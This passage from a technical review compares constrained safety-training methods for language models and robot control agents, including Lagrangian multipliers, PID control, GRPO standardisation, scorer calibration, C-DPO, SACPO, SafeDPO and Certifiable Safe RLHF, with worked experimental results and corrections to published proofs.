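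The reported training run went through more phases than the one for Safe RLHF. The starting model's cost exceeded the threshold, and λ soon hit its cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became less likely. Then λ, the reward and the cost oscillated together, with the cost close to the threshold. At the end, the reward and the cost levelled off and λ fell from the cap to zero.

While λ is at the cap, training is the same as with a fixed weight of that size, so the cap rather than the threshold determines the strength of the penalty. In the last phase, λ is at zero and only the KL penalty still restrains harmful answers, so the cost should climb again if such answers earn more reward. Ji and colleagues call this phase convergence. That may be right if the model had by then learned responses that are both safe and highly rewarded, but the run may also have stopped before the cost rose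 again.

Ji and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values of λ. The final models' win rates were about 70% for both helpfulness and safety and varied only slightly. Repeated runs are more informative than any single curve. But the cap on λ could explain part of the agreement, because the starting value hardly matters if every run soon reaches the same cap.

### Oscillation in robot control

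The most detailed evidence on oscillation comes from simulated robots, not language models. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym benchmark. In most of its environments, the cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier λ rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

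This matches the circling that theory predicts. Control engineers call the ordinary update integral control, because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues turned the update into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller by adding two terms:

λ = max(K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D, 0)

Δ is the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit, and I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. D is the latest rise in the cost, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary rule. The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises λ as soon as a violation appears and lowers it as soon as the violation starts to shrink. The derivative term, K_D D, raises λ while the cost is climbing, even before the cost reaches the limit.

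The illustration from the previous section shows why the proportional term helps. There, x is the excess cost and the KL penalty pulls the policy back with strength β. For small steps and no derivative term, the excess follows

x″ + (β + K_P) x′ + K_I x = 0

which also describes a weight on a spring. K_I is the stiffness of the spring, and β + K_P is the friction. The weight swings back and forth if (β + K_P)² is less than 4K_I. With β = 0.1 and K_I = 0.04, the excess oscillates under the ordinary rule and stops oscillating once K_P reaches 0.3.

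In experiments, a proportional gain (K_P) of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of integral gains (K_I), and the return stayed high. In four environments, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total constraint violation during training unless K_I was very large. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button-pressing task.

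Raising K_I alone also made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared. Yet *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, warns that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation. The two findings are compatible because the multiplier can keep oscillating even when the cost is steady. In Stooke and colleagues' run with K_I = 0.1, the cost was steady, but λ/(1 + λ), the cost's share of the combined weight, kept jumping between its extremes. The robot in effect alternated between training only for reward and only for safety, and its return fell.

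The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are ten times as large, the right multiplier is too, and K_P, K_I and K_D must grow by the same factor to reproduce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues avoid this retuning by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. With this correction, runs whose rewards differed by a factor of 100 had nearly identical curves. The same problem should arise in RLHF, where the scale of the reward depends on how developers trained the reward model, so a learning rate for λ that works with one reward model may not work with another.

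### Later tests of PID control

Other researchers have found less benefit from PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the ordinary rule, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both earned an average reward of 2.91. PID control had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83.00 against 64.07).

The largest comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on eight control tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. These are the average costs at the end of training on the four navigation tasks:

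| Task | Ordinary rule, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Ordinary rule, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.61 | 4.10 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 9.06 | 27.47 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 7.78 | 15.56 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 8.88 | 10.68 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

At a limit of 10, the ordinary rule met the limit on all four tasks and PID control met it on one. At a limit of 25, PID control met it on three tasks. The ordinary rule met it on one and missed it by less than 2 on the other three. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither rule is consistently better and that the ranking depends on the limit.

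Researchers mapped the trade-off between return and cost by training with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slope of the resulting curve is the extra return for each unit of cost allowed, and it can change sharply within one task. On the Goal task, loosening the cost limit from 10 to 25 raised the return under the ordinary update rule from 6.62 to 22.83. On the Circle task, it made almost no difference (42.43 and 41.80). Testing an update rule at a single limit can therefore be misleading.

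The study by Spoor and colleagues doesn't refute the findings of Stooke and colleagues. It tested a very gentle controller with no derivative term, setting both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. Its table also reports averages over the last 5% of training, which can hide oscillation.

Two papers from 2026 treat oscillation as an unsolved problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the ordinary rule and PID control still oscillate, and proposes a controller that reduced violations by up to 74%. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each situation. Separate multipliers would prevent safe situations from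 offsetting dangerous ones, but the researchers found that setting them this way makes oscillation worse with ordinary updates, because an overshoot in one situation spreads to similar ones. They add a penalty on the squared violation, which responds immediately and compensates for the multiplier's delay.

All of this evidence comes from control tasks. The robots' policies start untrained and learn over a long time, nearly 3,000 updates in Stooke and colleagues' longer runs. A language model is already competent when RLHF begins, a KL penalty restrains changes to its policy, and training often lasts a few hundred updates or fewer. Oscillation may therefore be weaker in language models, or training may end before a full cycle.

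### Why standard GRPO cancels the multiplier

With GRPO, the multiplier can rise without changing the policy at all. Suppose that a scorer estimates the probability p that a response gives harmful help. The reward on harmful requests is 1 − p, and the penalty subtracts another λp. Response i then receives

r_i = 1 − (1 + λ) p_i

GRPO first subtracts the group's average, which leaves −(1 + λ)(p_i − p̄), where p̄ is the average of p. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 1 + λ times the standard deviation of p. The factor 1 + λ cancels, and the advantage is

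A_i = −(p_i − p̄) / std(p)

Four responses with p = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 have advantages of 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52, whether λ is 0 or 100.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) gives this derivation. The cancellation is complete because the reward and the penalty on harmful requests depend on the same p. In Safe RLHF, the reward measures helpfulness, so r − λc can rank responses differently as λ changes. Standardising it would mainly fix the size of the update, much as Safe RLHF's factor 1/(1 + λ) does. In Han's setup, harmful requests carry no reward for helpfulness, so λ can only make them count for more relative to benign requests and the KL penalty, and standardising removes that effect.

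Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the general case. They scale the weights on the reward and the costs to add up to one. If GRPO standardises the combined score S, each cost C_k has an effective weight of

λ_k × std(C_k) / std(S)

and the same formula applies to the reward. Suppose that the reward and a single cost each have a weight of 0.5, that their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and that they are uncorrelated. The effective weights are then about 0.97 and 0.24, so the cost has only a quarter of the reward's influence. These weights change from one group of responses to the next, and changing one multiplier alters all of them.

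Their method, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately and applies the multipliers afterwards:

A = λ_R z(R) − λ_1 z(C_1) − λ_2 z(C_2) − …

where z means subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, both parts now have a weight of 0.5.

This repair is practical, but it does not restore the original Lagrangian. Dividing the combined score by one number changes only the size of a group's update, whereas standardising the parts separately also changes its direction. The multiplier then no longer measures the reward gained per extra unit of cost allowed. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective, and they rely on experiments to justify it.

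In the simplest experiment, an agent crosses a grid and may step on lava or run its battery low at a rate of up to 1% each. When Girgis and colleagues standardised the combined score, the agent became too cautious. Violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they standardised its parts separately, violations rose towards the permitted 1%, and the five runs differed less from one another.

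Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in a driving simulator and required 99% compliance with each of three rules. When they combined the reward and constraint terms into one score before standardising, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance on real scenes reached only 88.7%. Standardising the terms separately raised it to 92.8%, still short of the target. On mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. Separate standardisation raised correctness from 64.0% to 71.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.1% to 88.7% with a 7-billion-parameter one. PPO with a multiplier, which doesn't standardise within groups of responses, reached 60.4% and 89.1% respectively. None of these experiments tested harmlessness.

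### Limits on both harm and refusal

Han tested the repair on harmlessness, using Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, as the policy. Two constraints limit harmful help to 10% of harmful requests and refusals to 10% of benign ones. Safe RLHF has no limit on refusals.

A separate scorer reads each request and response. On harmful requests, it estimates the probability p_h that the response gives real help with the harm. On benign requests, it estimates the probability p_r that the response declines and the probability p_f that it usefully answers. The reward is 1 − p_h for harmful requests and 0.65 p_f + 0.35 (1 − p_r) for benign ones. After every policy update, each multiplier changes by

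λ ← λ + 0.5 × (average probability − budget), kept between 0 and 10

where the average is a moving average of p_h or p_r.

Training used 120 harmful and 200 benign prompts and ran for 80 steps, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt. Han chose harmful prompts that the untrained model complied with only some of the time, because a group of equally good responses gives GRPO no training signal. In the evaluation, a different model, Qwen3.8-Max, judged responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts not used in training.

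### When the multiplier settles, saturates or switches off

The multiplier responds to the scorer's average, which may differ from the true rate of harm or refusal. Let b be the scorer's bias, meaning its average minus the true rate, and let ε be the budget. Han proves that if λ stops changing, training is in one of three states:

| State | Multiplier | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between 0 and the cap | Exactly ε − b |
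| Switched off | 0 | At most ε − b |
| Saturated | At the cap | At least ε − b |

A multiplier between its bounds stops changing only if the scorer's average equals the budget, and that average is the true rate plus the scorer's bias, b. With a budget of 10%, a scorer that reads 4 percentage points too high enforces a true rate of 6%, and one that reads 5 points too low allows 15%. If the scorer reads 16 points too high, meeting the budget would require an impossible rate of −6%, so the multiplier rises to its cap. The proposition describes these states but doesn't show that training reaches any of them.

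This is the same problem as a misplaced zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model. Researchers usually check how well a scorer ranks responses, but a scorer can rank them perfectly and still give scores with the wrong average.

To test the proposition, Han distorted the scores without changing their order. The scorer was Jev, a model designed to return probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Raising its probabilities to the power 0.3 inflates them, so that 0.2 becomes 0.62, and cubing them deflates them, so that 0.2 becomes 0.008. Han also tried a calibrated version, described below. The changes affected only the penalty and the multiplier update, and the reward kept the original scores. The multipliers in this table come from one run and the harm rates are averages over three:

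| Probabilities | Final harm multiplier | State | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10.0 | Saturated | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | Settled | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84 | Settled | 5.8% |
| Deflated | 0.00 | Switched off | 12.2% |

Each version reached the same state in all three runs. Without any budget, held-out harm averaged 11.0%, so the switched-off budget gave no protection.

Saturation did surprisingly little damage. Held-out harm was about the same as with a settled multiplier, and in the one run with a reported figure, the model declined 5% of benign queries. One reason may be that the refusal multiplier also reached its cap and pushed in the opposite direction. The run was also short, at 80 steps. The inflated harm score averaged 0.46 on labelled training responses. At that average, λ would rise by 0.18 per step and take about 55 steps to reach 10. A longer run, or one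 without a refusal budget, could end differently.

### Calibrating the scorer

Jev's average was already close to the true rates. Han's main experiments instead used a scorer built from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model not specially trained for the task. It ranked harmful responses almost as well as Jev, but it gave benign requests an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the policy actually refused only 2% of them. The refusal multiplier therefore rose to between 1.5 and 3.0. It would eventually have reached its cap of 10, but only after far more than 80 steps. Meanwhile, it pushed the policy away from refusing, which made the harm budget harder to meet.

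Han corrected the scorer with about 200 labelled training responses per question, which reduced the bias to about 0.01. The correction uses an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases, to convert each raw probability into the rate observed among responses with similar scores. Han used the map for the penalty and the multiplier update but not for the basic reward, because a step function gives many responses the same score and GRPO learns from differences between scores. When Han used the map for the reward as well, in a single run with Jev, held-out harm was 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

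The main results are averages over three runs with the open scorer. "Unscaled" means GRPO subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation, which also preserves the multiplier.

| Advantages | Budget | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Held-out harm | Over-refusal (100 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | – | – | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Standardised separately | Uncalibrated | 2.10 | 2.42 | 7.6% | 2.7% |
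| Standardised separately | Calibrated | 1.92 | 0.00 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Unscaled | None | – | – | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Unscaled | Uncalibrated | 2.96 | 2.90 | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Unscaled | Calibrated | 2.48 | 0.01 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The drop from 8.9% to 4.8% appeared in every run, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Both repairs contributed. When Han combined a calibrated budget with standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but held-out harm was 10.2%, no better than without a budget.

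Held-out harm was also lower with calibration than with simpler corrections. In single runs with unscaled advantages, it was 7.1% with calibration, 9.0% when Han dropped the refusal budget and 9.5% when Han loosened the budget to 26%. Averaged over three runs, it was 6.1% with calibration and 9.1% when Han dropped the budget.

The gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images, harm was 28.9% with standard GRPO, 23.6% with the uncalibrated budget and 12.8% with the calibrated one. A larger policy, with 8 billion parameters, met the harm budget before training. Its calibrated multipliers stayed at zero, but training with the uncalibrated budget raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%, so a badly measured refusal budget can make a safe model more harmful.

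The same judge labelled the responses for calibration and evaluated the final models, which is a possible objection to the results. Han repeated the unscaled runs with labels from Llama-3.3-70B, and held-out harm was 6.6%, close to the original 6.1%. A judge that could see the images found more harm overall but the same pattern, and in one pair of runs harm fell from 20.8% to 12.6%. A human annotator checked 200 responses and agreed well with the main judge.

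### How often the model refused benign requests

Han reports over-refusal of at most 2% on 400 benign queries, but the table has 4.0% on 100 queries because the query sets differ. The 100 are held-out prompts from MOSSBench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky. The 400 appear to be these 100 plus 300 safe situations from another benchmark, on which the model refused fewer than 1%. On the harder MOSSBench prompts, over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, but this estimate is rough because the increase is only about three refusals per hundred queries.

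The method permits some increase in over-refusal. After calibration, over-refusal was below its 10% budget, so the refusal multiplier was zero and only the ordinary reward discouraged further refusals. A developer who wants a lower rate would have to lower the budget.

For comparison, Han gave the untrained model a written instruction to decline harmful requests. This reduced held-out harm to 5.0%, about as low as the calibrated budget, but the model also declined 25% of the 100 benign queries.

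### Changing the budget and fixing the weight

A budget is useful only if changing it changes the result. With Jev as the scorer, unscaled advantages and one run per setting, Han found:

| Harm budget | Multiplier during training | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.2% |
| 20% | Peaked at 0.98, then zero from step 53 | 12.0% |
| 10% | Rose to 2.0, then fell to 1.4 | 7.6% |
| 5% | Reached 3.8 and was still rising | 6.5% |

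A tighter budget produced a less harmful model, but the budget did not predict the rate of harmful responses on held-out prompts. Under the 20% budget, the multiplier fell back to zero once the model met the limit, and the final model was about as harmful as one trained without a budget. Under the 5% budget, the estimated rate on training prompts was still 9% when the run ended. The budget applies to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty, so the rate on other prompts will generally differ.

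Han also trained with fixed harm weights taken from the 10% run. A weight of 2, the multiplier's peak, gave 8.1% harm, statistically indistinguishable from the adaptive run's 7.6%. A weight of 1.42, the multiplier's final value, gave 12.0%, barely better than training with no budget. Han concludes that only the multiplier's path over training shows which weight works.

In theory, a multiplier that has converged should give the same policy when used as a fixed weight from the start. The failure at 1.42 suggests that the original run had not converged, and that much of its reduction in harm came from an earlier period when the multiplier was higher. The failure could also be due to chance. Across three runs with the 10% budget, harm fell from 12.2% to 7.6%, from 10.8% to 5.1%, and from 10.0% to only 9.8%. With that much variation, one run at each fixed weight is not enough to establish that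 2 works and 1.42 does not.

The size and length of the experiments limit the other results too. Most use a 2-billion-parameter model, 120 harmful training prompts and 2,560 sampled responses per run. When Han extended the run with the 5% budget to 120 steps, the multiplier settled. But in the 80-step run with the 10% budget, the multiplier only rose once and partly fell, so it could have been either approaching its final value or starting a slow oscillation.

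## How adaptive penalties compare with fixed weights and with methods that have no multiplier

Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B both safer and more helpful. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but only 2.45% of those from Beaver-v3, the model from the third round. Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores. Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness in the human comparisons, and 244.91 and 268.31 in GPT-4's. On the usual Elo scale, the human figures mean Beaver-v3 would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and about 80% for harmlessness.

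The helpfulness gain may be smaller on ordinary questions. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced SACPO, points out that the Safe RLHF study used the same provocative prompts to judge both helpfulness and safety. Judges tend to rate a safe answer to such a prompt as helpful too. In early experiments for the SACPO paper, Beaver-v2 got higher helpfulness ratings than the researchers thought it deserved.

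### What the multiplier may have contributed

These results compare the start and end of a long process, and the multiplier was one of many parts of it. The data, reward model and cost model also changed every round, and Dai and colleagues credit the attack prompts added from the second round on with making the later models more harmless. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so training on similar attacks should have especially improved results on that set.

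The first round evidently made the model much safer without any attack prompts, so those prompts cannot explain all of the improvement. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model classed 56% of responses as unsafe before this round (Alpaca-7B) and 9% after it (Beaver-v1). The same cost model was also used to train Beaver-v1, so the true reduction may be smaller.

To hold the responses constant, Dai and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary RLHF on single overall preferences for the first round's responses. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF, so more PPO training on the same responses doesn't account for all of Safe RLHF's gain. However, the experiment removed the separate labels, the cost model and the multiplier together, and any of them could explain the difference. Isolating the multiplier's effect requires a run with the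 same reward and cost models but a fixed weight.

### The test against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also compared an adaptive penalty with fixed weights. They trained models to maximise R − νC, where R is the reward, C is the cost and ν is a fixed weight of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the Safe RLHF model still improved more than either.

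This is good evidence that a designer can easily guess a bad weight. It is weaker evidence that an adaptive multiplier beats the best fixed weight, because the test included no weights between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 5, and the best one could lie in either gap. The test also used only one base model and one judge. According to the SACPO paper, the Safe RLHF study had 83 attack prompts. If GPT-4 judged responses to those prompts here, a win rate of 70% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and models with neighbouring weights would be hard to tell apart.

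Theory also makes a large advantage for the adaptive run surprising. Suppose a policy maximises R − νC − β KL for some fixed ν. No other policy can have a higher reward, a lower cost and an equal or smaller KL divergence from the starting model, because it would score higher on the same objective. If Safe RLHF beats a fully trained fixed-weight model on both reward and cost, it must therefore have moved further from the starting model. If it did not move further, either the fixed-weight model had not finished training or GPT-4's judgements differed from the reward and cost models' scores.

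The KL penalty may have differed between the runs. Safe RLHF divides the loss by 1 + λ during training, so its KL penalty grows relative to the reward as the multiplier rises. The formula for the fixed-weight runs has no division by 1 + ν. If training followed that formula as printed, with the usual KL penalty, the KL weight stayed at β even when ν was 5 or 100. Those models could then drift further towards whatever the cost model scored as safest. Part of Safe RLHF's advantage over the runs with high fixed weights could come from its stronger KL penalty.

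A more decisive test would train with fixed weights near the value where a multiplier settled, keep the same KL penalty, and repeat each run several times. The closest to this are Han's single runs, in which a fixed weight of 2 matched the adaptive multiplier and a weight of 1.42 did not.

### Constrained DPO: updating the multiplier between runs

Some methods keep the constraint but stop changing the multiplier while the policy trains. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, propose C-DPO, which trains the policy with DPO and adjusts λ only between training runs. Each cycle has three steps:

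1. Score both responses in every training pair by r − λc and label the one with the higher score as preferred.
2. Train the policy on these labels with DPO.
3. Generate four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measure the average cost, and change λ by 0.04 times the amount by which this exceeds the threshold.

For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the loss in the second step is

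L = −average of log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. Only the labels depend on λ. C-DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model, but it computes their scores for the training pairs once and reuses them in every cycle. After the last cycle, it returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the threshold. The whole procedure ran on a single graphics card.

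With a threshold of 0 and a starting value of 0.5, λ settled near 0.4. This is one of the clearer examples of a multiplier levelling off above zero, probably because every update follows a complete training run. Liu and colleagues then scored five models on 2,000 test prompts with the released Beaver reward and cost models:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B (starting model) | 1.78 | 10.63 |
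| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO at λ = 0.4 clearly beats Beaver-v1 on the stated problem of getting the highest reward with an average cost of at most 0. Beaver-v1's average cost was more than 11 points below that limit, and getting it that low reduced the reward.

But a method that meets a loose threshold precisely can produce a more harmful model than one that pushes the average cost further below it. The costs for λ = 0.4 have a spread of 16.7 around an average of −0.58. If they roughly followed a bell curve, nearly half of the responses would have a positive cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this model gives more harmful responses than the one with λ = 1. For example, when asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, it explained how to scout a route and hide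 the goods from customs, while the model with λ = 1 described how to import goods legally. Beaver-v1 also gave smuggling advice, despite its low average cost.

The comparison with Beaver-v1 also does not isolate the effect of the training method. C-DPO started from Llama 2, which is newer than the LLaMA model behind Alpaca-7B, and its starting model had already been trained on all of BeaverTails. C-DPO's training labels also came from the same reward and cost models that were later used to evaluate it.

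The code also departs from the theory. The proof that DPO finds the best policy for a given λ assumes random labels, with the higher-scoring response winning with probability σ(difference in scores), but Liu and colleagues always chose the higher-scoring response. A lead of 0.1 points then counts as much as a lead of 10, and the loss keeps falling as the policy pushes the two responses' probabilities further apart. The value 0.4 therefore balances cost and threshold for this procedure, but it need not be the true Lagrange multiplier. The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem by sampling the labels.

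### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

SACPO drops the automatic updates altogether, and the developer chooses the multiplier by trial. Its two training stages rest on splitting the best policy for a given λ, which is proportional to

π₀ exp((r − λc)/β) = [π₀ exp(r/β)] × exp(−λc/β)

The part in square brackets is, up to a constant, the best policy for helpfulness alone. Call that policy π_r. To reach the best policy for both goals, a developer can therefore start from π_r and train only for low cost, with a KL weight of β/λ. With DPO, the loss for the second stage is

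L = −average of log σ((β/λ) log[π(y₁)/π_r(y₁)] − (β/λ) log[π(y₂)/π_r(y₂)])

where y₁ is the safer response. A larger λ makes β/λ smaller, which lets the policy move further from the helpful model in order to become safer. Neither stage needs a reward model or a cost model, and the two stages can use different prompts and even different training algorithms.

The paper also bounds the right multiplier. Suppose that some cautious policy stays below the cost threshold by a margin ξ. At the optimal multiplier λ\*, the best policy maximises the Lagrangian, so its value is at least the cautious policy's value plus λ\*ξ. Rearranging gives

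λ\* ≤ (value of the best policy − value of the cautious policy) / ξ

where value means reward minus the KL penalty. If refusing everything costs 10 points of value and stays 5 points below the threshold, λ\* is at most 2. This narrows the search but does not finish it.

"Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization" (SACPO) tests a range of values for β/λ instead of updating λ during training, because measurements of a language model's performance are noisy and repeated training takes a lot of compute. It also proposes a variant, P-SACPO, which trains one model for helpfulness and another with a deliberately large λ, then averages their parameters. Changing the proportions of the average gives different compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. The theory does not guarantee that the averaged model behaves like a policy trained with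 an intermediate λ, but averaging worked well in the experiments.

The SACPO experiments used Alpaca-7B and the PKU-SafeRLHF data, as in Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and on the 83 attack prompts for safety. SACPO models trained with DPO in the safety stage had higher win rates on both measures than the Safe RLHF models, even though Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 were trained on more data. Results were much worse when the safety stage used KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The paper doesn't establish why KTO did worse.

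The order of the stages makes no difference in theory, and training for safety first usually gave comparable models, but the two orders differed noticeably at β/λ = 0.01. DPO evidently does not reach the exact optimum at each stage.

SACPO's results show that a developer can do without an adaptive multiplier by training several models and picking one. They do not show that SACPO meets a stated harm limit, because λ was chosen by its effect on win rates. SACPO's advantage over Safe RLHF also may not hold for every starting model. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF when both started from Alpaca-7B, but far less safe when both started from Llama-3.2-3B.

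### SafeDPO: no multiplier and no cost model

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires that no response be harmful, a constraint that Dai and colleagues gave up as impractical. It gives every harmful response a reward of minus infinity and leaves other rewards unchanged, so the formula for the best policy gives harmful responses a probability of zero. For this to work, the starting model must have at least some minimum probability of answering each prompt safely.

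No reward or cost model is needed to train towards this policy, because the infinite penalty settles every comparison between a safe and a harmful response. SafeDPO takes ordinary helpfulness preferences and edits them with the safety labels:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is harmful and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are harmful, the pair is dropped.

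Training then uses the DPO loss with one addition. Let G be β times the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, as in the loss for C-DPO. The SafeDPO loss is

L = −average of log σ(G − hΔ)

where h is 1 if the rejected response is harmful and 0 otherwise, and Δ is a margin that the developer chooses. For a safe response paired with a harmful one, suppose that G has reached 2. Without a margin, the loss is only 0.13 and the pair has little further influence. With Δ = 5, the loss is 3.05 and the pull towards the safe response is eight times as strong.

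Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ does not change the optimal policy, because the optimum has an infinite gap between safe and harmful responses, and subtracting a finite margin leaves it infinite. Real training stops at a finite gap, where Δ does matter. *BSO*, another 2026 paper on safety training, calls the margin a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective. In practice, Δ partly acts as a penalty weight, and the developer has to choose it without a harm limit to aim for.

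The experiments used about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Kim and colleagues reran Safe RLHF from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model as SafeDPO, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between C-DPO and Beaver-v1. Their slides describe SafeDPO's safety as near-perfect, at about 100%, but "at the cost of conservativeness". A third-party summary of *SafeDPO* reports 96.87% harmless responses and training 25 times faster than with Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues also tested DPO after removing every pair with a harmful preferred response from the data, and concluded that filtering alone is not enough.

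Outside tests confirm both the safety gain and its drawbacks. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight newer base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with SafeDPO, ordinary DPO and two other methods. Models trained with SafeDPO or DPO resisted harmful requests very well, but the quality of their answers fell and they refused more harmless requests. The comparison favours Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, because they tuned its settings and left the others at their published defaults.

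One cause of the lower quality may be that DPO losses depend only on the gap in likelihood between two responses. A model can widen this gap even while making the preferred response less likely, if the rejected one's likelihood falls further. On Gemma-2, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preferred responses became markedly less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO. The loss does not ensure that the probability they lose goes to good answers.

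### A fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold

Certifiable Safe RLHF keeps PPO, the cost model and the threshold, but fixes the penalty weight. Pandit and colleagues maximise

R(π) − λ V(π), where V(π) = max(C(π) − b, 0)

V is the amount by which the average cost C(π) exceeds the threshold b. Unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, this penalty disappears once the model meets the threshold, so the model gets no reward for becoming even safer.

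In the example from the background section, the best reward at average cost c is 8c − c² and the threshold is 1. An ordinary fixed weight of 8 pushed the cost down to 0. With the rectified penalty, the same weight gives a cost of exactly 1, because lowering the cost further would reduce the reward without reducing the penalty. Any weight of at least 6, the optimal multiplier, gives the same result. A smaller weight still leaves the cost above the threshold. For instance, a weight of 4 gives a cost of 2.

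This holds whenever strong duality does. At the optimal multiplier λ\*, no policy has a Lagrangian above R(π\*), the reward of the best permitted policy. If π̂ maximises the rectified objective, then

R(π̂) − λ\*V(π̂) ≤ R(π\*) ≤ R(π̂) − λV(π̂)

so (λ − λ\*)V(π̂) cannot be positive. If λ is larger than λ\*, V(π̂) must therefore be zero. A designer needs a weight that is large enough, which is much easier than finding the right one.

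Pandit and colleagues prove a different result that does not rely on duality. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, their theorem states that a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the violation to at most ε, and that π̂ has at least as much reward as π\*. The second part is correct, but the first needs a weight twice as large. Because π\* has no violation,

R(π̂) − λV(π̂) ≥ R(π\*)

λV(π̂) ≤ R(π̂) − R(π\*) ≤ R_max − (−R_max) = 2R_max

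The violation is therefore at most 2R_max/λ, and keeping it below ε in every case requires λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. The published proof reaches R_max/ε by assuming that π\* has an average reward of at least zero, but the theorem does not state this assumption.

A small counterexample confirms that the factor of two matters. Suppose R_max is 1 and ε is 0.1, so the theorem gives a weight of 10. A model can give a safe response, with a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the threshold, or a harmful one, with a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the threshold. The safe response scores −1 and the harmful response scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5. The model therefore prefers the harmful response and exceeds the threshold by 0.15, which is more than the theorem's bound of 0.1. With a weight of 20, the harmful response scores −2, so the model prefers the safe one.

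The error is easy to fix. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so the rewards can be shifted to make the lowest one zero, and then R_max/ε is enough. The KL penalty used in training loosens the bound further, by β times the KL divergence of π\* divided by λ.

The bound is also weak at realistic weights. If rewards range from −5 to 5 and λ is 30, the violation can be up to 0.33, a third of the cost model's scale from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to the policy that maximises the objective, which PPO may not find. Like the constraint in Safe RLHF, the bound limits only the average cost.

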